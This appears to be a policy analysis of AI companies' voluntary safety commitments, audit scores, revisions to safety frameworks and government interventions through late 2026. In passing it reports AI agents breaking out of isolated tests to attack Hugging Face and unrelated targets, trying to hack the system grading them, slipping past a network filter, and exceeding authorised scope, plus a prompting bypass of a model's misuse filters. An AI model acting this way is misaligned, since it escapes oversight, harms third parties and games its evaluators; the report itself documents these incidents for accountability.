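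OpenAI got the point for limiting access to model weights because it had described an internal service that manages access to sensitive resources, including weights. Anthropic did not get that point because its safety framework discussed access management tools but did not specifically mention restricting access to weights. Yet Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic the point for storing its weights securely, partly because it was introducing two-party controls to protect them, which normally stop any one person from acting alone. A more generous grader could have accepted these controls as evidence of limited access too, which would have tied Anthropic with OpenAI for first place.

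As far as the researchers knew, Palantir, a data analytics company, did not develop frontier models, so it had no frontier model weights to protect. Their detailed table gives Palantir full marks for this promise and reports an average of 23% across the 16 companies. Their abstract reports 17%, which is the average if Palantir scores zero. The choice of how to score one company therefore raises the average for the worst-kept promise by more than a third.

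Two of the researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 76%. The whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. If both graders had awarded points at random, each at the final rate of 53%, they would have agreed about half the time, so their agreement was roughly halfway between chance and perfect. The order of the top four companies, each one point apart, therefore means little. The 21-point gap between OpenAI and Apple is much too large to be explained by disagreement between graders. The team published a reason for every score, which lets companies and readers challenge its decisions.

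Some companies had already given more favourable accounts of their own records. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models' abilities and limits. The researchers counted that material as public reporting, but required information sharing to go beyond published material. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who report security flaws, but did not say that the scheme covered its AI systems. Anthropic published a page listing the actions it had taken on each commitment, which makes its claims easier to check but doesn't show that the actions were sufficient.

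The graders could also be lenient. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. A point means a company did something to keep its promise, but it may also have done things that undermine it.

### Transparency from 2023 to 2025

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has a longer record on one of the promises, public reporting. Researchers score developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering topics such as training data, computing power, risk testing and how people use the finished model. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) published the third edition as *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Two of these researchers, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, also worked on the study of the White House promises.

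The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 41 in December 2025. The first two editions used the same indicators, but the researchers changed how they gathered evidence. In 2023 they searched for public information themselves, while in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports. Companies disclosed new information on about 17 indicators on average, which explains much of the rise. They did so at the researchers' request, not because of any promise to the government.

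The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. They also had to gather the evidence for six companies themselves, including Anthropic and Mistral. Among developers scored in both editions, Amazon lost two points, Anthropic five, Google six, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Mistral had supplied a report in 2024, so part of its drop may be because it stopped cooperating with the index.

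Some companies did become more secretive, regardless of what effect the new indicators had. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it did not. Its overall score was still among the highest.

The index also allows a rough comparison between companies that signed the White House promises and companies that didn't. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs formed the top group in 2025, averaging 78, and only IBM had signed. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all signed in the first round and were in a middle group that averaged 36. The comparison doesn't support the idea that signing made companies more transparent. It doesn't show that signing made them less transparent either, because the top three sell mainly to businesses, which may insist on better documentation.

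### The AI Safety Index

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is a broader assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators from public sources and a survey of companies, then sent it to seven outside experts. Each expert gave letter grades in the areas they knew best and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each of six areas, then averaged the six results.

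| Company | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C or C+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

The index's table gives OpenAI a C, but its text gives a C+. A C+ starts at 2.3, and the C is more consistent with how the institute graded Anthropic, whose 2.66 it did not round up to the 2.7 needed for a B-. Assuming four experts graded each area, OpenAI would have earned a C+ if two of them had graded it one step higher in one area, so its apparent decline since the winter is too small to mean much.

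The rubric changed less than the transparency index's. The institute kept 35 indicators from the winter edition, added two on safety incidents and military use, and added one expert to the panel. These changes could still have affected xAI, which the panel criticized over reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to create sexual images of minors. For the first time, xAI also did not return the survey, which left the experts with less to assess.

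Comparisons with the first edition, from 2024, are even weaker. That edition covered six companies and gave Anthropic a C and the others D+ or lower, according to an article quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*.

The experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as the voluntary system eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement. Anthropic's safety framework still received the highest grade, a B-, because it was the most detailed even after the change. An audit that compares conduct only with the latest version of a promise can miss this kind of retreat, because a company can remove a pledge before it becomes inconvenient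 and so never break it.

### The safety frameworks promised in Seoul

The Seoul commitments of 2024 provide a much simpler test, because each company promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a list of these frameworks. In March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* included eleven published frameworks, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It also included one from xAI marked as a draft, and it is debatable whether a draft kept the promise. METR's later *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve, without the draft label.

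By November 2025, eight of the twenty companies that had signed the commitments, including all three Chinese signatories, had published no framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Two signatories, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), still had none when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline. The institute's experts nevertheless gave companies without frameworks a little credit for signing safety commitments.

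The main American developers published the safety frameworks they had promised in the Seoul commitments, although they faced no penalty for failing to. The fixed deadline probably helped. The commitments also require developers to hold back a model in extreme cases. Publishing a framework costs a company much less than holding back a profitable model, so its record on the first promise is weak evidence of how it would act on the second.

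The documents varied in quality. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that companies had fallen short overall. But *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, in Journal of Cyber Policy, notes that many frameworks, including those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, addressed serious dangers such as biological weapons and models that deceive their makers.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, assessed twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries. A score of 0% on a criterion means the framework does not mention the principle, and 100% means its measures are exemplary, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). In SaferAI's July 2025 ratings, Anthropic scored highest at 35%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, Meta at 22%, Google DeepMind at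 20% and xAI at 18%. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had scored higher in October 2024.

A low score of this kind doesn't mean that a company broke its promises. If one company published a two-page framework and followed every word of it, while another published an excellent framework and ignored it, the second would get the better score. Stelling and colleagues also found many commitments worded too vaguely for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them, a problem that more careful auditing can't solve.

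### Disclosure and conduct

All these audits depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. Suppose one company lets only twelve employees access its model weights but doesn't disclose this, while another publishes a strict access policy but gives 300 people access anyway. Under Wang and colleagues' rules, only the second company gets the point.

Companies can have good reasons not to publish security details, which might help a thief. Of the eight White House promises, only the one on public reporting required them to publish anything. The researchers still think companies could safely disclose more, because for each point on protecting weights, at least one company had published enough to earn it. That is a fair criticism of the companies' openness, but a score of 0% doesn't prove that a company left its weights unprotected.

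The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true. Its experts ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, largely because of the company's broad testing and work with outside testers. They could not have learned from published documents that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns internally months before the Hugging Face hack. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

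The survey came closer to showing what companies actually did. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished their work only after a period of broad use of the model inside the company. This doesn't break the 2023 promise, which concerned testing before public release. The disclosure is more convincing than a claim of thorough testing because the company volunteered it even though it was unflattering. Companies that ignored the survey avoided such admissions, although this may have lowered their grades.

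The grades may also reflect the graders' views about what companies ought to do. One of the institute's indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A developer could test its models carefully and still reject that proposal. Another indicator is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. One of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation. It is hard to estimate how much such views affect the grades because the experts set their own weights and the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

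Ties to industry could push scores the other way. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, before the transparency index was finished. Wan and colleagues state that they had already settled the scores by then, that he then left the project, and that Bommasani independently reviewed his contributions.

### Scores before and after changes in federal policy

The average transparency score rose after Biden signed his executive order in October 2023 and fell after Trump revoked it, but other things also changed between editions, as the table shows.

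| Editions compared | Change in scores | Change in method | Federal policy in between | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency index, October 2023 and May 2024 | Average up from 37 to 58 | Companies submitted their own reports | Biden order and its reporting duty | Wan and colleagues |
| Transparency index, May 2024 and December 2025 | Average down from 58 to 41 | New indicators, new companies, fewer company reports | Biden order revoked; AI Action Plan published | Wan and colleagues |
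| AI Safety Index, winter 2025 and summer 2026 | Meta up; Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek down; OpenAI unclear | Two new indicators and one new expert | Order against state AI laws; legislative proposal of March 2026 | Future of Life Institute |

Changes in method therefore make both shifts in the transparency index harder to interpret. The AI Safety Index is more consistent, but it shows Meta improving and xAI declining, though both are American companies under the same federal policy. Any effect of that policy must have been smaller than the differences between companies, or have depended on those differences.

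Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024, less than three weeks before Trump revoked the Biden order. Their scores alone can't show whether companies became less careful afterwards, but they could serve as a baseline for a later study using the same 30 indicators.

The scores also can't show that the promises worked, because the researchers did not score the companies as they were before July 2023 and every company in the study had signed. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%, but the researchers suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the promises better. OpenAI might have earned most of its 25 points without signing. The researchers recommend that signatories of future commitments report what they did to keep them, partly to clarify what they would have done anyway.

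The most recent federal measures came too late for any of these audits. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, the day after Trump signed the order on early access to models, and the White House accord followed in September. None of the scores track spending on testing or the number of testers, where the effect of a receding threat of regulation should appear first.

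## Before and after: how commitments changed with federal policy

Comparing successive versions of a safety framework can reveal withdrawn promises that audits miss. A commitment becomes weaker if the developer may now do something the old text ruled out, or if the developer does less than it promised. It becomes stronger if the new text rules out more, or if the developer takes a costly precaution that no federal rule required. Federal policy can only have caused changes that came after it or that developers made because they expected it, and the evidence that it caused a change is stronger where a developer named policy as a reason.

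### Revisions under the Biden order

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, two months after the White House promises. It set out levels of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and tied each to what a model could do. The original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

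Anthropic loosened parts of the policy in October 2024, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The new version let staff reassess models after six months' worth of smaller improvements instead of three. Anthropic explained that the three-month schedule had pushed its teams to run frequent tests instead of better ones. Staff also no longer had to use tests chosen in advance or keep a fixed sixfold buffer between a model and the next danger threshold. But the new version added a threshold for models that speed up AI research and required staff to make a positive case that a model was well short of each threshold.

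Biden's order was still in force at the time, and Trump won the election three weeks later. Developers were therefore relaxing some details of their frameworks before federal policy changed direction.

### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI rewrote its framework on 15 April 2025, 85 days after Trump revoked the Biden order. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development.

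The new version added a clause that allows OpenAI to lower the safeguards it requires in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical model there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

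If Harbour AI's filters stopped 99% of requests for help with breaking into networks, and Lantern AI released an equally capable model whose filters stopped 60%, a clause like OpenAI's would let Harbour relax its filters until they stopped only 61%. Harbour could argue that this added little danger because attackers would use Lantern's model anyway. If a third company then released a similar model with no filters, Harbour could remove almost all of its filtering, and so could Lantern if it had the same clause. A federal minimum that bound all three companies would stop the least careful one from setting the standard for the others.

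Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause and of another change, which made it voluntary to test a model's ability to spread disinformation. OpenAI wrote in the framework that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would address persuasion through its usage rules instead.

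OpenAI gave several reasons for the rewrite, including more frequent releases and a growing number of laboratories at the frontier, but did not cite federal policy as one. The Decoder noted that the update came shortly after reports that OpenAI had cut the time it spent on safety reviews, which also suggests commercial pressure to move quickly. OpenAI may have left out a reason, but the reasons it gave support competition as the cause.

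### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In the spring of 2025, Google fell short of its safety commitments, though the commitments themselves had not changed. It had told the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on significant new models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, and about three weeks later published its first safety document for the model, a short model card. Google regarded the March version as an experimental release that did not yet need one.

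The 2023 promise set no deadline, so Google could say it had kept its word. But people were already using the model, whatever the company called it, and they had no safety report during the weeks when outsiders knew least about it. The lapse came nine weeks after Trump revoked the Biden order. Google may have been less worried about the federal government, or it may have been rushing to beat OpenAI, and one late report isn't enough evidence to tell which.

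### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its framework with version 3.0. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old framework defined the safeguards that would keep risk acceptable at each capability level and committed the company to pausing if it could not provide them. The new version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which the company says it cannot follow alone.

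Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, defined at the time as those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show it has contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic must then match them. Neither promise applies when Anthropic is level with a careless rival, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. The first promise may rarely apply. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports Amodei's view that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

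In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) blamed the combination of ambiguous tests, "an anti-regulatory political climate" and requirements at the higher levels that a single company could hardly meet. On the tests, it said that its models now passed most quick checks of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. On the requirements, it cited the research organization RAND, which had judged that its own top standard for protecting model weights could not currently be met without help from national security agencies. Firstpost reports that the company, speaking to *Business Insider*, also attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

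This is the clearest documentary link between federal policy and a weaker commitment, but it came 400 days after Biden's order was revoked, so it was hardly an immediate reaction. Anthropic's explanation also differs from the usual theory of regulatory threat, in which a company restrains itself to prevent a law and relaxes when the law becomes unlikely. Anthropic says it had hoped that reaching its thresholds would persuade governments to act, and that they were too slow. On this account, the company restrained itself partly to encourage a law, and gave up part of that restraint when none came. Both accounts predict a weaker promise in early 2026, so the change alone doesn't show which is right. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in attributing the change to Washington and its rivals rather than to its own commercial plans.

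Some duties became stricter. Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, obtain an outside review of it in some circumstances, and keep a public list of safety goals. It released one report with the new policy in February and another in August. One goal was an automated system that could find ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty program. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished this in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, but the example shows that a target with no penalty for missing it can still produce real work.

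Critics objected to the exchange. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that Anthropic replaced firm barriers to release with arguments that only the company itself has to find reasonable. In April, Anthropic added that it might pause in other situations too. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 3.4, says the company would "strongly consider" doing so, which does not commit it to pausing.

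Anthropic was more cautious with its next big model, Mythos, than anyone reading only its new framework would have expected. In February 2026, the same month it withdrew its promise to delay, it began holding Mythos back, and it continued to do so until June. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei's estimate that this probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

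### Precautions that no federal rule required

Anthropic had also tightened its safeguards in May 2025, four months after the Biden order ended, by switching on its ASL-3 protections. These include filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and stronger security for model weights. Its framework called for them once a model crossed a danger threshold. Tests didn't establish whether the model had crossed it, and Anthropic chose to act as if it had. The company later described the cost as reasonable, so the decision reveals little about how much income it would sacrifice. In the same month, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated employees stealing weights.

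Developers gave up much more for the precautions they took in summer 2026. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, which investigated in August, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although they were supposed to be working in isolation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described the agents attacking targets unrelated to their task and trying to hack the system that graded them. He warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

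OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. After its models broke into three organizations during badly configured tests, Anthropic also stopped some outside cyber tests and paused riskier training for several weeks.

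In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to halt development of a model with Critical capability until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026, according to Reuters, the company could not rule out that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached that level in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter controls. It confirmed the Critical level on 1 September and began releasing the model to selected customers two days later, limiting its full hacking abilities to a small group. The promise influenced what OpenAI did, but the company itself decided when the safeguards were good enough.

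A second, broader pause followed after an agent in training got past a network filter on 20 September and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped all other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models. Later that month Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Withholding a finished model is stronger evidence of caution than adding a paragraph to a framework. No federal rule required OpenAI to shelve the release, and the White House accord had not yet been signed.

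Anthropic's most important concession was to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Amodei promised this on 12 September and compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. METR began this work in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, though not to customer data or the models' design. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

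These terms are better than the ones Anthropic first wanted. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Other evaluators still have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews the biological and chemical chapter of the August Risk Report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that the company will wait longer if its security and alignment work is not ready by then. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, staff will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable, but they may use it for safety and security work. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models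 to improve safety* (2026) reports that the company had also paused general release of new advanced models.

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company decides for itself what counts as safety research and what counts as capability research. METR's staff might be able to check both, if their access extends that far. The delay is probably real, because Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus that it had put off training for more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

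### The changes beside the federal timeline

| Date | What changed | Direction | Federal policy at the time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes a framework with a promise to pause | Stronger | White House promises made in July; Biden order about to come | Anthropic |
| October 2024 | Anthropic tests less often and drops fixed tests, but adds a threshold for AI research | Unclear | Biden order in force | Anthropic |
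| March 2025 | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before its first safety document | Weaker | Biden order revoked; AI Action Plan in preparation | Google |
| April 2025 | OpenAI allows itself to lower safeguards if a rival is careless | Weaker | As above | OpenAI |
| May 2025 | Anthropic stops requiring protection against sophisticated insiders | Weaker | As above | Anthropic |
| May 2025 | Anthropic switches on ASL-3 safeguards | Stronger | As above | Anthropic |
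| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its general promise to pause and adds Risk Reports | Weaker on release, stronger on disclosure | Order against state AI laws in force | Anthropic |
| February to June 2026 | Anthropic withholds Mythos | Stronger | White House drafts, scraps and replaces an order on early access | Tech Trenches |
| July 2026 | Anthropic redefines its threshold for automated AI research | Unclear | Voluntary June order in force | Anthropic |
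| July to September 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training and testing | Stronger | As above | OpenAI; Anthropic |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Stronger | Accord signed at the end of the month | Reuters |
| September to October 2026 | Anthropic promises, then admits, embedded evaluators | Stronger | Accord signed between the promise and METR's start | Amodei; CNA |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delays training and tries a 14-day wait | Stronger | Democrats have won Congress; accord has no dates yet | Mynavi News |

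Most of the weakened commitments date from the 13 months after the Biden order was revoked, which fits the view that federal policy was responsible. But Anthropic turned on costly safeguards in the same period, and the strictest precautions came while the main federal standard was a voluntary order. The table also draws heavily on Anthropic, which publishes dated logs of its revisions, so companies that publish less will have fewer of their retreats recorded.

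### What developers asked of government

The rules a company asks for or opposes help show why it restrains itself. A company that does so to avoid regulation should oppose binding rules, whereas one that fears careless rivals should want rules that bind those rivals.

In March 2025, when the White House was collecting comments for its AI Action Plan, OpenAI proposed that companies cooperate voluntarily with federal agencies in exchange for relief from state AI bills. Google also wanted federal law to override state rules. Anthropic asked the government to tighten export controls on chips and to keep its own ability to test models for national security risks. OpenAI's request fits the first motive much better than the second.

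The companies moved towards binding rules in 2026, but at different speeds. OpenAI published a legislative proposal in June. The Institute for Security and Technology found that it covered the preemption of state law in far more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors that the rest of the proposal depended on. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a testing system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. In the accompanying *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei complained that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. Axios reported his main request in its headline, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

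On 9 September, eight weeks after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported. This was a large change from its request for voluntary cooperation 18 months earlier. But a national law can replace stricter state laws, so calling for one doesn't prove that a company wants tighter limits overall.

Senior staff at several laboratories made a related argument about competitive pressure in their July 2026 letter, which the four subscribers later cited in their lawsuit. The letter supports the second motive. The staff have shares and careers at stake, so they are not neutral, but they know more than outsiders about how their employers make decisions.

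Anthropic's lobbying that autumn was less consistent than its essays. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, lists the draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law, and a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed its models' break-ins on misconfigured tests rather than misaligned goals, a position it later retracted. Amodei replied to Nathan Calvin, the critic who first compiled the list, with counterexamples of choices that had put the company at a disadvantage, including its support for California's SB 53, a law on safety frameworks and incident reports.

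By 30 November Amodei had moved further and wanted federal law to be a minimum in most areas, with states free to go beyond it. His five principles would require developers to assess risks before they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, not only before release. Officials could block training as well as sales. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, more than four times the 14 days Anthropic has adopted for itself. A company that followed the rules would still be liable for damage caused by its own negligence, according to Mynavi News.

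The midterm elections took place between the draft bill and this essay, and the incoming majority was hostile to preemption. Anthropic may have been adjusting to the new Congress, to critics such as Calvin, or both.

### Which explanation fits which change

Competition best explains the weaker promises of 2025 and 2026. OpenAI's clause mentions rivals directly, and Anthropic told reporters that competition had intensified. Anthropic's policy also describes the danger that developers with the weakest protections will set the pace if careful ones stop. Late safety reports are a likely result of hurried releases. But competition can't explain why OpenAI abandoned a product in September 2026, when its rivals were as close as ever.

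Incidents explain that period far better. OpenAI announced its first pause 29 days after it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and its second within days of another escape. Amodei gave two reasons for promising embedded evaluators. One was the attack, and the other was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. That second worry was older than the attack. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) discusses Anthropic's June proposal for a coordinated, verified pause.

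Rising capability also explains the decision to withhold Mythos and the safeguards of May 2025, when Anthropic's framework worked roughly as intended. The delay announced in November had mixed causes. Amodei said no incident had prompted it, but the industry had just seen agents break into other companies and had good reason to raise its standards. Mathur reports that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems and was moving over 100 more employees to safety and security work.

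Anthropic's public listing explains some of the publicity about the delay. The company filed its prospectus on 26 October, which included the delay among the risks to investors, and its shares began trading on 19 November. Eleven days later, Amodei presented the delay as evidence of responsibility. A listing gives a company reasons to look safe and legal reasons to describe its conduct accurately. It gives no obvious reason to postpone the next product, and Anthropic had begun the delay before it filed.

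The threat of liability probably encouraged caution after July 2026, when OpenAI faced a class action over the Hugging Face intrusion. It can also make promises vaguer, because a company that says it "will pause" is easier to accuse of deception than one that says it will consider pausing. This might have influenced Anthropic's wording in February. But the company did not give it as a reason, and it also added detailed Risk Reports, which give plaintiffs more material to use in a lawsuit.

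State and European laws best explain why frameworks survived while the federal government was hostile to regulation. Anthropic notes that California, New York and the European Union have begun requiring them, and it addresses those laws in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. thezvi reports that Calvin criticized this document as weaker than the main policy, with nothing binding about models used only inside the company. Moving the legal duties into a separate document may have made it easier for Anthropic to loosen its voluntary policy.

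Federal policy explains less of the change in commitments than the dates alone suggest. It helps explain why Anthropic withdrew its pause promise, because the company said so, and perhaps why it later changed its position on preemption. It may also have made companies more comfortable with the lapses of spring 2025. There is little evidence that it caused the precautions of summer 2026. Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's access, but Amodei had promised that access 17 days before anyone signed the accord. Companies may have expected federal action after the attack, in which case the attack influenced them partly through fear of regulation. Outsiders would need internal documents to separate the effect of that fear from the effect of the attack itself.

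### Learning or retreat

Anthropic calls its policy a "living document", and OpenAI says it is constantly refining its practices. This is a reasonable defence of changing their commitments. Companies wrote the first frameworks when models were mainly chatbots, and nobody could have specified good tests for abilities that did not yet exist. Companies would also be reluctant to adopt strict rules if they could never relax them. Anthropic also warned in earlier versions of its policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

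The defence that a company is learning holds when it changes a rule because of new evidence about a danger or about which safeguards work, but if only the cost of the rule or the behaviour of its rivals has changed, the company is retreating. Relaxing a rule just before a model would trigger it deserves more suspicion than relaxing it years ahead. If companies are learning, some of their revisions should also make rules stricter.

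By these criteria, Anthropic's less frequent testing in 2024 looks mostly like learning, because it cited test quality as a reason and tightened other parts of the policy. OpenAI's clause looks like a retreat, though a conditional one that OpenAI would have to announce. The clause depends entirely on what rivals do, and a careless rival doesn't make OpenAI's own model less dangerous. The defence doesn't apply to Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google did not revise its promise.

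Anthropic's May 2025 change to its standard on insiders is harder to judge. The company argued that biological misuse was more likely to come from large numbers of users bypassing the filters than from a few employees stealing weights. That may well be right, but Anthropic reached this conclusion in the month the standard first applied, so an outsider can't tell whether it had learned something or had found the original standard too difficult to meet.

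Version 3.0 contains both. Anthropic had learned that its thresholds were too ambiguous to show clearly when a model had crossed them. But uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous is at least as good a reason to pause as it is to drop the promise to pause. Anthropic also gave up the promise because it feared pausing while careless rivals moved ahead, a situation it admits had not yet arisen.

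Anthropic's July 2026 revision of its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research shows why wording needs close attention. If Harbour's problems became hard enough to halve its researchers' speed, but AI tools doubled their output, progress would continue at the old rate. Under the new definition the model would not have crossed the threshold, although half the progress would depend on AI. Anthropic reasons that a steady rate gives no sign of runaway improvement, which is fair. But two months later Amodei wrote that AI was advancing drastically faster, mainly because it was contributing to its own development, so the company was adjusting the definition at about the time it began to matter.

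A developer could settle many of these doubts by stating, each time it revises its framework, whether any current or planned model would have triggered the old rule. H.R. 9925 would require large developers to publish a justification for material changes to their frameworks, but it wouldn't require them to include this information.

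## Case reports: when the federal government intervened directly

A developer that revises its safety framework months after a change in federal policy may have done so for many other reasons. The link is easier to see when officials act against one company by name and it responds within days, as happened twice with Anthropic in 2026. In February and March, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, punished the company for keeping two limits on how the military could use its models. In June, the government made Anthropic withdraw its newest models after learning of a way around their safeguards. The FTC has also opened an inquiry into AI developers, but so far it has only demanded documents.

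### The order to suspend Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has strong filters against misuse and went on general sale. Mythos 5 has fewer filters, and only a small group of partners doing defensive security work received it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for such a model. This gave officials some reason to look closely at the new filters.

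Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, the government sent Anthropic an export-control directive. Export controls restrict which technology can go to foreigners, and letting a foreign national use controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred every foreign national from both models, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

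The directive barred only foreign nationals from using the models, but it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A check at login might not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that the controls could also cover requests sent by other companies' software. If a bank in Ohio ran an agent that passed questions from an Indian programmer to Fable 5, Anthropic might see only the bank's account.

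The letter did not explain the government's concern. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic later traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its filters. In one case, the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If these results are correct, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. However, Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a strong interest in making its product available again.

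Anthropic's main objection was that nobody can make a model fully resistant to such bypasses, so developers would have to stop releasing new models if one narrow bypass justified a recall. This is a good argument against a standard of no known bypasses. Officials may have applied a different standard, such as whether attackers could extend the bypass to more dangerous tasks, but they had not stated any standard that the company could meet or dispute. Anthropic did not object to the power itself, and repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process with clear and fair rules.

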